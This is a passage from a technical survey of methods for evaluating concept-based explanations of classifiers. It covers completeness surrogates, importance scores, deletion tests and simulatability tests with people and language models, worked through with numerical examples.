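The trained classifier gets a perfect score in every row. The fixed rule works only when "red" means red, and in the last row it does almost as badly as guessing (2.8%). A fixed rule is a better test, but nobody knows the correct rule for an ordinary photograph classifier.

Evaluators can still measure how much the training contributes by drawing as many random directions as there are concepts, training a map for them with the same settings, and using the resulting accuracy in place of chance. Suppose, for illustration, that random directions gave an accuracy of 60% on the animal classifier. The explanation with 74% would then score (0.74 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.47 instead of 0.82. Without a measured figure for random directions, readers can't tell whether 0.82 is a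 good score.

### A surrogate with nothing to train

SURF, short for Surrogate Faithfulness, removes the training altogether. Kumar and Ahuja multiply each concept's score by its importance for a class and add the results:

predicted class score = Σₖ importanceₖ × concept scoreₖ.

If the concepts "stripes" and "grass" have scores of 2 and 1 in a picture, and importances of 3 and 0.5 for "zebra", the predicted score for "zebra" is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5, plus the constant from the model's final layer. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be no more complicated than the reasoning people must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If people need a network with a million parameters to make that connection, the concepts haven't explained the prediction to them.

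SURF then measures two errors over all classes. One is the average absolute difference between the model's raw class scores and the predicted ones. The other is the probability error, which adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, halves the total and averages it over the images. Three classes are enough to show why label agreement can't replace it:

| | Lion | Tiger | Leopard | Same label as the model? | Probability error |
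|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | |
| Explanation A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.40 |
| Explanation B | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.05 | No | 0.03 |

Explanation A agrees with the model's label but turns a near tie into a confident prediction. Explanation B reproduces the near tie almost exactly but counts as a failure because it swaps the top two classes. A user who wants to know why the model nearly answered "tiger" would learn much more from B.

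The probability error can also miss mistakes. When a model is very confident, the other classes have probabilities close to zero, so errors in their scores barely affect the probability error. If the model's raw scores are 10, 3 and 1, and the explanation's are 10, 1 and 3, the second and third classes have swapped places. The probability error is below 0.001, while the average error in raw scores is 1.33. The raw-score error can also be misleading, since adding 10 to every raw score produces an error of 10 without changing the probabilities. Subtracting each image's average score first would fix this.

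### Seven methods on one scale

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven unsupervised methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. To match the other methods, the SAE had 505 features, five for each of the 101 classes, and could use five at a time.

| Method | Error in raw scores | Probability error | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
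| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The top four methods are practically tied on label agreement, although their probability errors range from 0.195 to 0.628. For comparison, the fully random explanation from the earlier check had a raw-score error of 3.17 and a probability error of 0.883, although it used one concept per class. The last four methods in the table do no better than the random explanation on raw scores.

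CRAFT's probability error is also about the same as the random explanation's, yet it predicts the model's label for 90.6% of images. This can happen when the predicted scores are in roughly the right proportion but far too small. For example, raw scores of 10, 2 and 1 make the first class almost certain, while 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01 still favour it but give each class a probability of about a third. Part of CRAFT's error may therefore come from the scale of its importances rather than its choice of concepts.

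The SAE also had the lowest errors on two other networks, but another method had better label agreement on each, so the ranking depends on the measure. On VGG11, the SAE's probability error was 0.567, against 0.616 for ICE, but it agreed with the model's label for only 62.4% of images, against 93.7% for ICE. On InceptionV3, its probability error was 0.226, against 0.327 for MCD, but its label agreement was 72.0%, against 89.1% for MCD.

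Two further tasks tested how well the methods generalise. On a network that predicts facial attributes, MCD was best, matching 96.6% of attributes, compared with 81.9% for the SAE and 76.1% for ICE. On a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, only the SAE and CDISCO could run. The SAE's explanation differed from the model's estimate by an average of 3.67 years, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The SAE's average difference was smaller than the model's own average error of 5.14 years.

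Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the model. Their case against the methods in the bottom half of the table is strong, at least for explanations that users read as weighted sums. A value of 0.195 means that the explanation assigns about a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. Whether that is unfaithful depends on the purpose, since it is too much for someone studying near ties but may be acceptable to someone who only needs the label.

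### Where SURF stops being informative

When concepts come from a layer before the final one, even a complete list could get a poor SURF score. For example, the output might depend on whether an odd number of three concepts are present. No weighted sum of the concept scores would reproduce that output, but Yeh and colleagues' score would be 1 because the later layers can compute the non-linear part. For an earlier layer, evaluators therefore need a measure that runs the later layers of the model.

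Even at the final layer, the weighted sum favours MCD and HU-MCD, because Kumar and Ahuja set these methods' concept importances by projecting the model's class weights onto the concept directions. They note that this choice relates directly to MCD's definition of relevance and lets SURF reproduce the output faithfully. They also set to zero the part of the activations that the two methods leave unexplained, so neither gets credit for information that users can't interpret.

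CRAFT is at a disadvantage because it measures importance by how much the output varies when a concept varies, which gives a size but no direction. Its concept scores can't be negative either, so a weighted sum of them can only raise a class's score. This probably explains why CRAFT matched only 19.6% on the face attributes, far worse than tossing a coin. Most faces lack most attributes, so a surrogate that marks almost every attribute as present will be wrong for most of them. The result is good evidence that CRAFT's importances don't work as weights, but weak evidence about whether its concepts are the right ones.

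The conversion removes even more from the method of Yeh and colleagues. The method learns its concepts together with a non-linear map, which SURF removes. The benchmark also keeps only the five most important of 100 shared concepts for each class, whereas the original method uses all of them together. The label agreement of 6.3% is therefore a good reason not to read those concepts as a weighted sum, but it does not measure their completeness in the original sense.

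Finally, SURF does not measure whether an explanation is meaningful. An explanation that just copies one direction per class from the model gets a perfect score, even though it amounts to "this is a zebra because its zebra score is high". A benchmark should therefore never rank methods on SURF alone. Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting it together with an evaluation of interpretability.

### What to report for the animal classifier

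At the final layer, the evaluators could use SURF's two errors and label agreement, all calculated on the same images. At earlier layers, they could rebuild the activations and run the rest of the model on them. Some methods, such as ICE, have their own way of rebuilding activations. For the others, a linear map fitted by least squares is a good default, because it has a single best solution and can't fail to train, as the map in Kumar and Ahuja's check apparently did. It can still recover the activations from random directions if there are enough of them, so it also needs a random baseline.

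If the evaluators train a more flexible map, they should publish its size and training settings along with two control scores. The first control replaces the concepts with the same number of random directions. The second gives the map the layer's full activations, from which it should reach the model's own accuracy of 90%. If it reaches only 70%, training has failed, and a low completeness score is not evidence that the concepts are incomplete.

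The experiments described here justify requiring a random baseline and at least one error measure that covers all classes, but not a universal pass mark. Nobody has shown how low the probability error must be for an explanation to be useful, and the threshold may differ between a user who wants to check a label and one who wants to know which other animals the classifier nearly chose.

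## Measuring importance

A concept can be clear to everyone and belong to a complete set, yet matter little to a particular prediction. Researchers therefore assign each concept an importance score and test whether the scores are correct. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) argues that existing methods compute these scores by implicitly applying attribution methods, the techniques behind heatmaps, to concepts instead of pixels. The usual tests also come from the attribution literature and have the same problems as the tests used there.

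### The TCAV score

The TCAV score starts from a derivative. For a picture x and a class c, let h_c be the function that turns the layer's activations into the score for that class. The effect of a tiny push along the concept vector v is

S(x) = ∇h_c(Φ(x)) · v,

where ∇h_c lists how fast the class score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. It counts signs and ignores sizes, as an invented example with five pictures of zebras shows:

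| Concept | Effect of a push in each picture | TCAV score | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Stripes | 4, 3, 5, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.6 | 2.36 |

Grass comes first, although a push towards stripes has over 200 times the average effect.

A random direction also raises the class score for some pictures, so a TCAV score needs to be compared with the scores of random vectors. Evaluators train these vectors to separate one set of random images from another, then test whether the concept's scores differ significantly from the random ones. The random vectors score about 0.5 on average, because swapping the two sets reverses the vector. A score well below 0.5 can also be significant, and means that the concept tends to lower the class score. The comparison doesn't correct the ranking in the table, since grass has the more consistent sign and would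 pass the test more easily.

Fel and colleagues add that the gradients of neural networks are noisy, and that the noise in the score grows with the distance between the chosen layer and the output. Yeh and colleagues object that a derivative can miss concepts with a non-linear effect. Suppose a model's score for a class is x + y − 2xy, where x and y are each 1 if their concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The score is 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise. A small increase in x raises the score in a picture with only the first concept and lowers it in a picture with only the second. If the class contains equal numbers of both kinds of picture, the first concept has a TCAV score of 0.5, the same as an average random vector, even though predicting the class requires knowing whether that concept is present.

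### ConceptSHAP

ConceptSHAP, the measure that Yeh and colleagues propose, handles such cases because it looks at combinations of concepts. It divides a set's completeness score among its concepts. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. With m concepts, the importance of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)].

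Here S runs over every set of concepts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of concepts in S, and η is completeness. The formula gives the average gain in completeness from adding concept i, over every possible order of adding the concepts.

Two concepts have only two possible orders. Suppose the first concept alone has a completeness of 0.5, the second alone has 0.2, and both together have 0.8.

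| Order | Gain from the first concept | Gain from the second concept |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second, then first | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two importances add up to 0.8, the completeness of the pair. Only ConceptSHAP satisfies this condition together with three others: interchangeable concepts get equal importance, a concept that never adds to completeness gets zero, and if a completeness score is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's importance is the same weighted sum of its importances under those two. In the x and y example, the pair has a completeness of 1 and each concept gets half.

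A concept's ConceptSHAP value depends on the other concepts in the list. Adding an exact duplicate of a concept with a completeness of 0.6 gives each copy a value of 0.3, though the model hasn't changed. Yeh and colleagues reduce this problem by removing one of any two vectors whose dot product exceeds 0.95. Even so, a ConceptSHAP value from a list of 10 concepts isn't comparable with one from a list of 50.

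The exact calculation also quickly becomes infeasible as the number of concepts grows. Four concepts form 16 subsets, but the animal classifier's 53 concepts form about nine quadrillion, and by definition each subset needs its own best map back to the activations. Yeh and colleagues therefore estimate the values with KernelSHAP, a regression method that can work from a sample of subsets.

### Four film-review concepts that do not add up

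The film-review model from the previous section has only four concepts, so its values are easy to check. Yeh and colleagues also tested these concepts by adding five phrases typical of a concept to the end of every test review and measuring the model's average prediction, where higher means more positive. Without the added phrases, the average prediction was 0.516.

| Concept, with some of its frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction with its phrases | Change |
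|---|---|---|---|
| 1: worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2: not, even, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3: character, life, love | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4: excellent, perfect, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

The first condition requires the importances to add up to the completeness of the set, but the four importances add up to 0.901 and the completeness is 0.97. Rounding can account for at most 0.007 of the difference. Yeh and colleagues don't discuss the difference, so any explanation would be a guess.

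The regression is probably not the cause, because it could have used all 16 subsets, and the standard version of KernelSHAP forces the values to add up. Errors in the completeness of intermediate subsets can't be responsible, because they cancel out in the sum. One likely cause is that the 0.97 comes from a different training run than the importances. The other is that the empty set scored above zero, which would lower the sum, because the values add up to the completeness of the full set minus that of the empty set. An accuracy of 52.8% with no concepts, instead of 50%, would explain the whole gap. Evaluators can make this easy to check by publishing the completeness of the full and empty sets next to the importances.

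The last column shows that two measures of importance can rank concepts differently. Concept 1 moves the prediction almost three times as far as concept 2 but has a lower ConceptSHAP value, and concepts 4 and 3 show the same reversal. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 may be better at catching mildly negative reviews that concept 1 can't explain. If so, neither ranking is wrong. The change in prediction measures how far a concept can push the model's output, while ConceptSHAP measures how much the concept helps to recover the model's predictions once the other concepts are known. Evaluators therefore need to specify which they mean by "the most important concept".

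### Sobol indices

CRAFT has a third way of assigning importance, which Fel and colleagues took from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect its output:

1. Write the activations as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a coefficient.
2. Multiply each coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, so that every concept fades by a different amount.
3. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and record the class score.
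4. Repeat many times, and work out how much of the variation in the score involves each concept.

The result is the total Sobol index. If M stands for the random numbers and Y for the class score, the index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all of M except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the average variation that remains when only concept i can change. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the multiplier. If Y = M₁ × M₂, each index is 4/7, or about 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because the total index includes the full joint effect for both concepts, whereas ConceptSHAP divides it between them.

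The index has no sign, so it would still be 0.1 for the second concept if Y were 3M₁ − M₂. It also does not measure the importance of a concept's absence. A network may recognise a horse partly by its lack of stripes, but the stripes coefficient in a horse picture is already zero, so multiplying it by a random number does not change it.

At the final layer, evaluators can calculate a concept's importance rather than estimate it. HU-MCD, the method of Grobrügge and colleagues, follows MCD in splitting an image's activations into one part per concept and multiplying each part by the class's weights. These products, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts don't cover, add up exactly to the class score. Unlike a Sobol index, each contribution can be positive or negative.

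### Sufficient and destroying sets

To test an assignment of importance, evaluators change the concepts it ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes. Ghorbani and colleagues based their test of ACE on the smallest sufficient and smallest destroying concepts, defined at the start of the report. These two sets can differ in size. If a network can recognise a police van by either its logo or its lettering, one concept is sufficient, but both must be removed to destroy the prediction. A removal test alone would therefore make the logo look useless, because the network can still recognise the van by its lettering. If the network needs both concepts, removing either one destroys the prediction.

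Ghorbani and colleagues cut 1,000 validation images into segments, assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it resembled most, and then added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores. Removing the top five concepts made more than 80% of the correct predictions wrong. Showing only the top five brought the network to "within 80% of the original accuracy", which presumably means 80% of it. These results give an upper limit on the size of the smallest set of concepts that would have each effect. Finding the smallest set itself would require searching all combinations, of which there are over 33 million for 25 concepts.

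They also plotted the results for a random order and for the reversed order. These controls are essential because removing any five concepts damages a picture. The random order shows how much of the drop comes from damage in general, and the reversed order shows whether the ranking distinguishes important concepts from unimportant ones. But the controls don't account for the area removed. If the top five concepts cover 60% of a typical picture and five random ones cover 30%, part of the difference may come from the extra area. A further control could remove random segments with the same total area as the top concepts.

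### Deletion and insertion curves

Most later tests record the model's performance after every step and summarise the resulting curve by an area. For a deletion curve, the evaluator removes concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and a steep fall suggests a good ranking. For an insertion curve, the evaluator starts from a blank input and adds concepts in the same order, so a good ranking should produce a steep rise.

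Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, give a formula for each. Their method changes the factorisation behind ICE and CRAFT by adding a penalty when the rebuilt activations lead to different class probabilities. For r concepts, their deletion score is

C-Del = Σₖ (accuracy₀ − accuracyₖ) / (r + 1),

where accuracyₖ is the accuracy after removing the top k concepts and the sum runs from 1 to r. This is the area above the curve, so higher is better. Fel and colleagues report the area below the curve, for which lower is better, and they track the raw class score instead of accuracy.

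Here is the calculation for an invented explanation with four concepts:

| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | Four | C-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Random | 100% | 85% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Least important first | 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 0% | 0.28 |

The drops in the first row are 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. They add up to 3.2, and dividing by 5 gives 0.64. A random ranking would still score about 0.45, so the informative figure is the gain of 0.19 over random.

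The maximum C-Del score also depends on the number of concepts, r. If accuracy fell to zero when the first concept was removed, C-Del would be r / (r + 1), which is 0.83 for 5 concepts, 0.96 for 25 and 0.98 for 50. Bhusal and colleagues find that deletion scores improve sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then level off. The maximum score follows the same pattern, so part of their result comes from the formula. Dividing by r would remove this dependence.

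Their results for a ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts for the factorisation methods, were:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 |

FACE scores best on both deletion and insertion. Bhusal and colleagues describe ACE as substantially worse than the factorisation methods, but ACE beats ICE on deletion and does much worse than ICE on insertion. A paper that reported only one of these metrics could therefore rank either ACE or ICE higher, depending on which metric it chose.

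FACE's lead on deletion also mixes how well its concepts preserve the model's predictions with how well it ranks them by importance. By the formula, the curve starts from the accuracy on rebuilt activations, before anyone removes a concept. CRAFT's reconstruction kept only 40% of the correct predictions for the class "train" in COCO, another image dataset, which limits its deletion score for that class to 0.38 however well it ranks its concepts. FACE trains its concepts to preserve predictions and kept 100%, which is a real advantage in completeness but little evidence that it measures importance better.

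Chance accuracy also affects the deletion score. On photographs of faces sorted into four classes, such as grey hair or wearing a hat, FACE scored only 0.635. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the model's decisions there are simpler. A more mundane explanation is that with every concept set to zero, the final layer always outputs the same label, which is right for a quarter of the pictures if the classes are equally common. Even if accuracy dropped to 25% as soon as the first concept was removed and stayed there, the score would be only 0.72.

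The cleanest design keeps the concepts fixed and changes only their order, so differences in concept quality between methods can't affect the result. Fel and colleagues did this with 100,000 ImageNet images and five random seeds. Removing or adding CRAFT's concepts in order of their Sobol indices gave steeper curves than doing so in order of their TCAV scores. The result also held for concepts from principal component analysis and two other techniques. However, Sobol indices are computed by shrinking coefficients towards zero, and the test sets coefficients to zero. This similarity should favour Sobol indices, so the result is weaker evidence that they would do better under a different kind of removal.

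### Five ways to remove a concept

| Removal | Where it has served | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paint its pixels grey | ACE; one of two tests of CDISCO | Grey may mean something to the network, and the outline stays visible |
| Fill its pixels from their surroundings | MCD | The filling may restore the concept |
| Mask its pixels in every layer | HU-MCD | The edge of the mask can reveal or erase a shape |
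| Set its coefficient to zero | CRAFT, FACE | Zero may not mean "absent", and other concepts may carry the same information |
| Set its weights to zero | The other test of CDISCO | The network changes for every picture and for other concepts that share the weights |

The first three work on the picture. Masking is the most careful of them. The network processes the picture together with a map of the hidden area, and discards activations that depend only on hidden pixels. Near the edge, the standard procedure fills a narrow band with the average of neighbouring visible pixels, which could erase the round shape of a tightly cut-out car tyre. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore let the first layer see the unmasked picture and start masking afterwards. If a mask covers more than a quarter of the picture, they shrink it, because the outline of a masked background would otherwise reveal the object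 in front. They call the strategy pragmatic and admit that it isn't flawless, and it applies only to convolutional networks.

The last two work inside the network, so they don't require replacement pixels. They can only be used with methods whose concepts correspond to parts of the activations or weights, which rules out ACE because its concepts are clusters of image segments.

### Two objections

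Kumar and Ahuja consider all of these tests unreliable. Their first objection is that nobody knows how to remove exactly one concept. A baseline, the value that replaces the concept, would have to erase it completely and leave every other concept unchanged.

The two-unit layer from the start of the report shows the difficulty. Let the stripes vector be (0.6, 0.8) and the grass vector (1, 0). A picture with activations (5, 4) is then 5 times stripes plus 2 times grass. Three reasonable ways of removing the stripes give three different results:

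| How to remove the stripes | Activations left | Score on the grass vector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | (5, 4) | 5 |
| Set the coefficient to zero | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Set it to an average value, say 1 | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 |
| Subtract everything that lies along the stripes vector | (1.28, −0.96) | 1.28 |

The grass score falls every time, although nobody meant to remove grass. This happens because the two vectors overlap, as concept vectors usually do.

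The last row also illustrates the second objection. One activation has become negative, which can't happen in a layer that ends with a ReLU step. The altered activations are "off the manifold", meaning outside the region that real inputs occupy. A non-linear network can behave unpredictably there, so accuracy may drop only because the input was strange. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploits this weakness. Researchers changed how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs, so that tests based on altered inputs, such as deletion, no longer revealed its dependence on undesirable features. The model still used those features on real inputs.

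Both objections rest on experiments with feature attributions. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the objections also apply to concepts, but they left deletion tests out of the comparison they used to validate SURF, their alternative. So there is a good argument for distrusting deletion tests of concepts, but less direct evidence of how often these tests give misleading results.

### How far the objections reach

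The second objection is much weaker at the final layer. Where only a weighted sum follows, removing a concept changes each class score by the concept's coefficient times its weight, however odd the remaining activations look. This largely applies to FACE's tests, since only averaging and a linear classifier follow the layer it explains. However, the test adds little there, because anyone could calculate the effect from the weights. The result isn't obvious at earlier layers, but the objection is also strongest there.

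A random-order control helps at any layer. If strange inputs alone caused the drop, removing concepts in random order would produce a similar curve. A large gap between the curves is therefore evidence for the ranking, but not proof, because some removals may produce stranger inputs than others. Using both deletion and insertion curves also helps. The input is most artificial at the end of a deletion curve, when little remains, and at the start of an insertion curve. If a ranking does well early in the deletion curve and late in the insertion curve, its score depends less on how the network responds to near-blank inputs.

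Kumar and Ahuja mention two remedies that are more thorough. One is marginalisation, which averages the model's output over many possible values of the removed concept. Suppose the output is the concept's coefficient minus 2, or zero if that is negative, and five other pictures have coefficients of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4. Running the model with each value gives an average output of 0.4, but running it once with their average, 1, gives 0, so inserting a single typical value isn't a substitute for marginalisation. The other remedy is to allow only realistic changes, which requires an accurate model of what realistic inputs look like. Both take a lot of computation, and a poor model of the inputs would bring the original problem back.

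Replacing coefficients with values from other pictures is a practical compromise. Each value then occurs in real data, although the combination may not. For example, a picture of a polar bear could get the coefficient for "jungle" from a picture of a gorilla.

Recent work still includes tests that alter inputs. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audits explanations of retinal photographs by perturbing regions of the picture and recording how the scores for concepts such as blood vessels change. It then fits a surrogate model that predicts these changes from the perturbations. For concepts from a medical segmentation model, the surrogate explained about 85% of the variation. This figure measures how predictable the scores were on altered photographs, but scores can be perfectly predictable even on pictures that no camera would produce.

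### Which test to fix

For the animal classifier, the evaluators could remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero at the layer where the method found it. This is the easiest removal to repeat exactly, and it doesn't require choosing a shade of grey to cover pixels. They would then repeat the test, replacing the coefficient with its values from 20 random pictures and averaging the outputs. If two methods change order under the second baseline, the report should call the comparison undecided. ACE would need a separate test with masked pixels, and its score shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

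The evaluators should use the method's own ranking of concepts, most important first, calculated on the tuning images and fixed before scoring. Using sixteen concepts per prediction would match the number the evaluators chose to display. The main control would be ten random orders of the same concepts, with the reversed order as a check that the ranking runs in the right direction. A pixel-based test also needs the control for area. The evaluators should compare TCAV, ConceptSHAP and Sobol indices as measures of importance on the same set of concepts.

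Researchers should publish both curves in full, including the accuracy before the first removal and after the last, and report the area under the curve as a gain over the random order. The random-order control is most worth making compulsory, because it takes little extra computation and a deletion score is almost meaningless without it. The reasons for using zero as the main baseline are mostly practical. Researchers still dispute whether a deletion test at an earlier layer measures faithfulness at all, so a claim about importance there should also hold under a test that doesn't remove anything, such as adding typical phrases to a film review.

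## Testing whether the explanation helps someone predict the model

Someone who understands how a classifier works should be able to predict its output for a new input. Simulatability measures how well people, or language models standing in for them, can do this after studying an explanation. The score depends on the whole explanation, so it can be low because the concepts leave out something the classifier uses, because the importance scores are wrong, or because the reader doesn't understand the words and pictures that present the concepts. Since a low score doesn't show which of these went wrong, evaluators still need the separate measures.

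*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

### The test with people

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues designed the forward test that several later studies adapt. Participants studied images together with a classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted the classifier's output for new images. Explanations were hidden at this second stage because one that gave away the prediction would otherwise get a perfect score. A second group studied the same images and predictions with no explanation, and a third saw an uninformative heatmap. The usefulness score is the first group's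 accuracy divided by the second group's.

A study of 1,150 people tested whether heatmaps helped them predict a classifier's output. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. By the third session, participants predicted its output with 62.9% accuracy without explanations and 84.1% with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method. On ImageNet pictures, half of which were misclassified, none of the six heatmap methods improved the overall score.

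Fel and colleagues then ran the same test on concepts. CRAFT beat ACE and every heatmap method in two of the three scenarios, but not on the ImageNet pictures. A version of CRAFT that showed only its general concepts, without heatmaps marking where they appeared in each picture, also beat ACE in those two scenarios, so CRAFT's advantage over ACE doesn't depend on the heatmaps.

Newer human studies differ too much in design for their scores to be compared with each other, or with those from the 125-person study of concept lists described earlier. *VisionLogic* (2025) follows Colin and colleagues closely, training participants on 5, 10 and 15 images and testing them on 7 new ones without explanations. Sun and colleagues instead showed the explanation while participants predicted the output. Their display included each concept's contribution to the classes, so participants could probably read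 the answer from it. In *Clarity* (2026), participants judged from the displayed concepts whether a model was correct, which is a different skill from predicting its output.

### How ConSim works

In ConSim, Poché and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model. One of their classifiers sorts short biographies into ten professions, and the test runs as follows:

1. Extract concepts for all ten professions together from the classifier's second-to-last layer. Represent each concept by the five words that activate it most, such as "dental", "tooth" and "teeth".
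2. Give the simulator (the language model) a description of the task, the names of the professions and the important concepts for each one. Plus and minus signs show how strongly a concept counts for or against a profession. Leave out concepts that have less than 5% of the total importance for every profession.
3. Show it 20 biographies with the classifier's predictions. Some prompts also list the concepts that contributed to each prediction.
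4. Have it predict the classifier's output for 20 new biographies, with no explanation.
5. Count how many of its answers match the classifier's, whether or not the classifier was right.

The classifier gets half of the 40 biographies wrong, so a simulator that always named the true profession would score about 50%. The baseline prompts are the same but leave out the concepts. Some prompts also replace the professions with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator can't solve the task itself. Poché and colleagues repeated the test with five sets of 40 texts, separate from the two sets they had used to tune the number of concepts.

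Since raw scores aren't comparable across datasets with different numbers of classes, Poché and colleagues compared methods in pairs under identical conditions, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. A method beats another if it gets at least half of the points, and its rank depends on how many others it beats. With 20 test texts, each text is worth five percentage points of the score. Winning by one text counts as much as winning by ten, so the ranking shows how consistently a method wins but not how much it helps.

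The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator and covered five classifiers and more than 23,000 settings. These are the ranks by dataset:

| | Biographies | IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Emotions in tweets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Independent component analysis | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
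| Single units as concepts | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| No explanation | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Principal component analysis | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Non-negative factorisation performed best on every dataset, but it could run on only two of the five classifiers, the two that Poché and colleagues had retrained to have non-negative activations. On IMDB, every other method did worse than giving no explanation.

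SVD came last overall even though it scores higher than its competitors on several standard metrics. For a given number of directions, it reconstructs the activations with the smallest possible squared error, so it is bound to do well on metrics that reward reconstruction. But it packs information from all the texts into as few directions as possible, and the resulting concepts can be hard to use. In a later experiment with biographies, SVD's main concept for "dentist" consisted of words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against the class, while the SAE's concept had "Dentistry" and "teeth".

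### What the simulator already knows

That later experiment is in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a replication led by ConSim's first author. On a task with three professions (dentist, physician and surgeon), the SVD and SAE explanations had the same average score, 0.712, so the simulator apparently did as well with poor concepts as with good ones.

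This problem was already visible in the original experiment, where GPT-4o-mini did no better with explanations than without them when the prompts included the real class names. In the replication, concepts raised the scores of three of the four simulators, generally by only one to three percentage points, and lowered those of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only the task and the class names. The clearest failure was on IMDB, where simulators were judging the reviews' sentiment instead of predicting the classifier's output. They matched the true label for over 90% of the reviews but the classifier's prediction for only about half. Explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output generally lowered the scores.

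Hiding the class names creates another problem: if an explanation links "Class_0" to "surgery" and "surgeon", the simulator can work out what the label means and then solve the task itself. To test this, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues used the class names themselves as concepts, which gives no information about how the classifier works. An explanation that reveals how the classifier differs from an ordinary reader should beat this list of names, but with hidden labels the list beat every real method. It scored 0.022 higher than the SAE on average, and 0.138 higher than no explanation.

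All four simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step. Today's strongest models may use explanations better, but they will also be better at solving the task without them.

### Separating the gain from the guess

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines simulatability as the accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy without them. Suppose the evaluators of the animal classifier test a simulator on 100 pictures, half of them misclassified. The figures are invented:

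| What the simulator studies | Correct predictions matched, of 50 | Errors matched, of 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and predictions only | 47 | 13 | 60% |
| The same, with concepts from random directions | 47 | 15 | 62% |
| The same, with the real explanation | 46 | 20 | 66% |

The simulator scores 66% with the explanation and 60% by guessing without it, a gain of 6 points. Random concepts produce 2 of those points, perhaps by making the simulator look more closely, so the content of the explanation accounts for the other 4.

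The gain also depends on the mix of pictures. Weighting the rows by the classifier's usual 90% accuracy gives the simulator an overall accuracy of 87.2% without an explanation (0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 26%) and 86.8% with one (0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 40%). The explanation helps the simulator anticipate mistakes but makes it slightly less accurate on a typical set of pictures. Here too, evaluators should report results separately for the classifier's correct predictions and its errors.

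A ratio, such as the one Colin and colleagues use, can be the same for very different improvements. Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% gives 1.10, and so does raising it from 90% to 99%, although the second improvement removes nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes.

### How well language models stand in for people

Testing with language models costs far less than testing with people. ConSim's main experiment cost about $7, while Colin and colleagues paid about $50 to test one method in one scenario with 30 people. Tests with language models are also easier to repeat under the same conditions, at least if the models' weights are public. In a smaller ConSim experiment, non-negative factorisation ranked first with GPT-4o-mini and with two Gemini models. However, the wording of the prompt affects the scores. In the replication, a new prompt format raised them for eight of ten prompt types, while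 the rankings stayed similar (a correlation of 0.87).

Consistency between language models isn't evidence that they agree with people. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown human participants would produce the same ranking. They rely on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated one human study with seven language models. The best models reproduced six of the human study's nine statistical results, and agreement was highest on the prediction task. But the study compared two kinds of written explanation and didn't include concepts.

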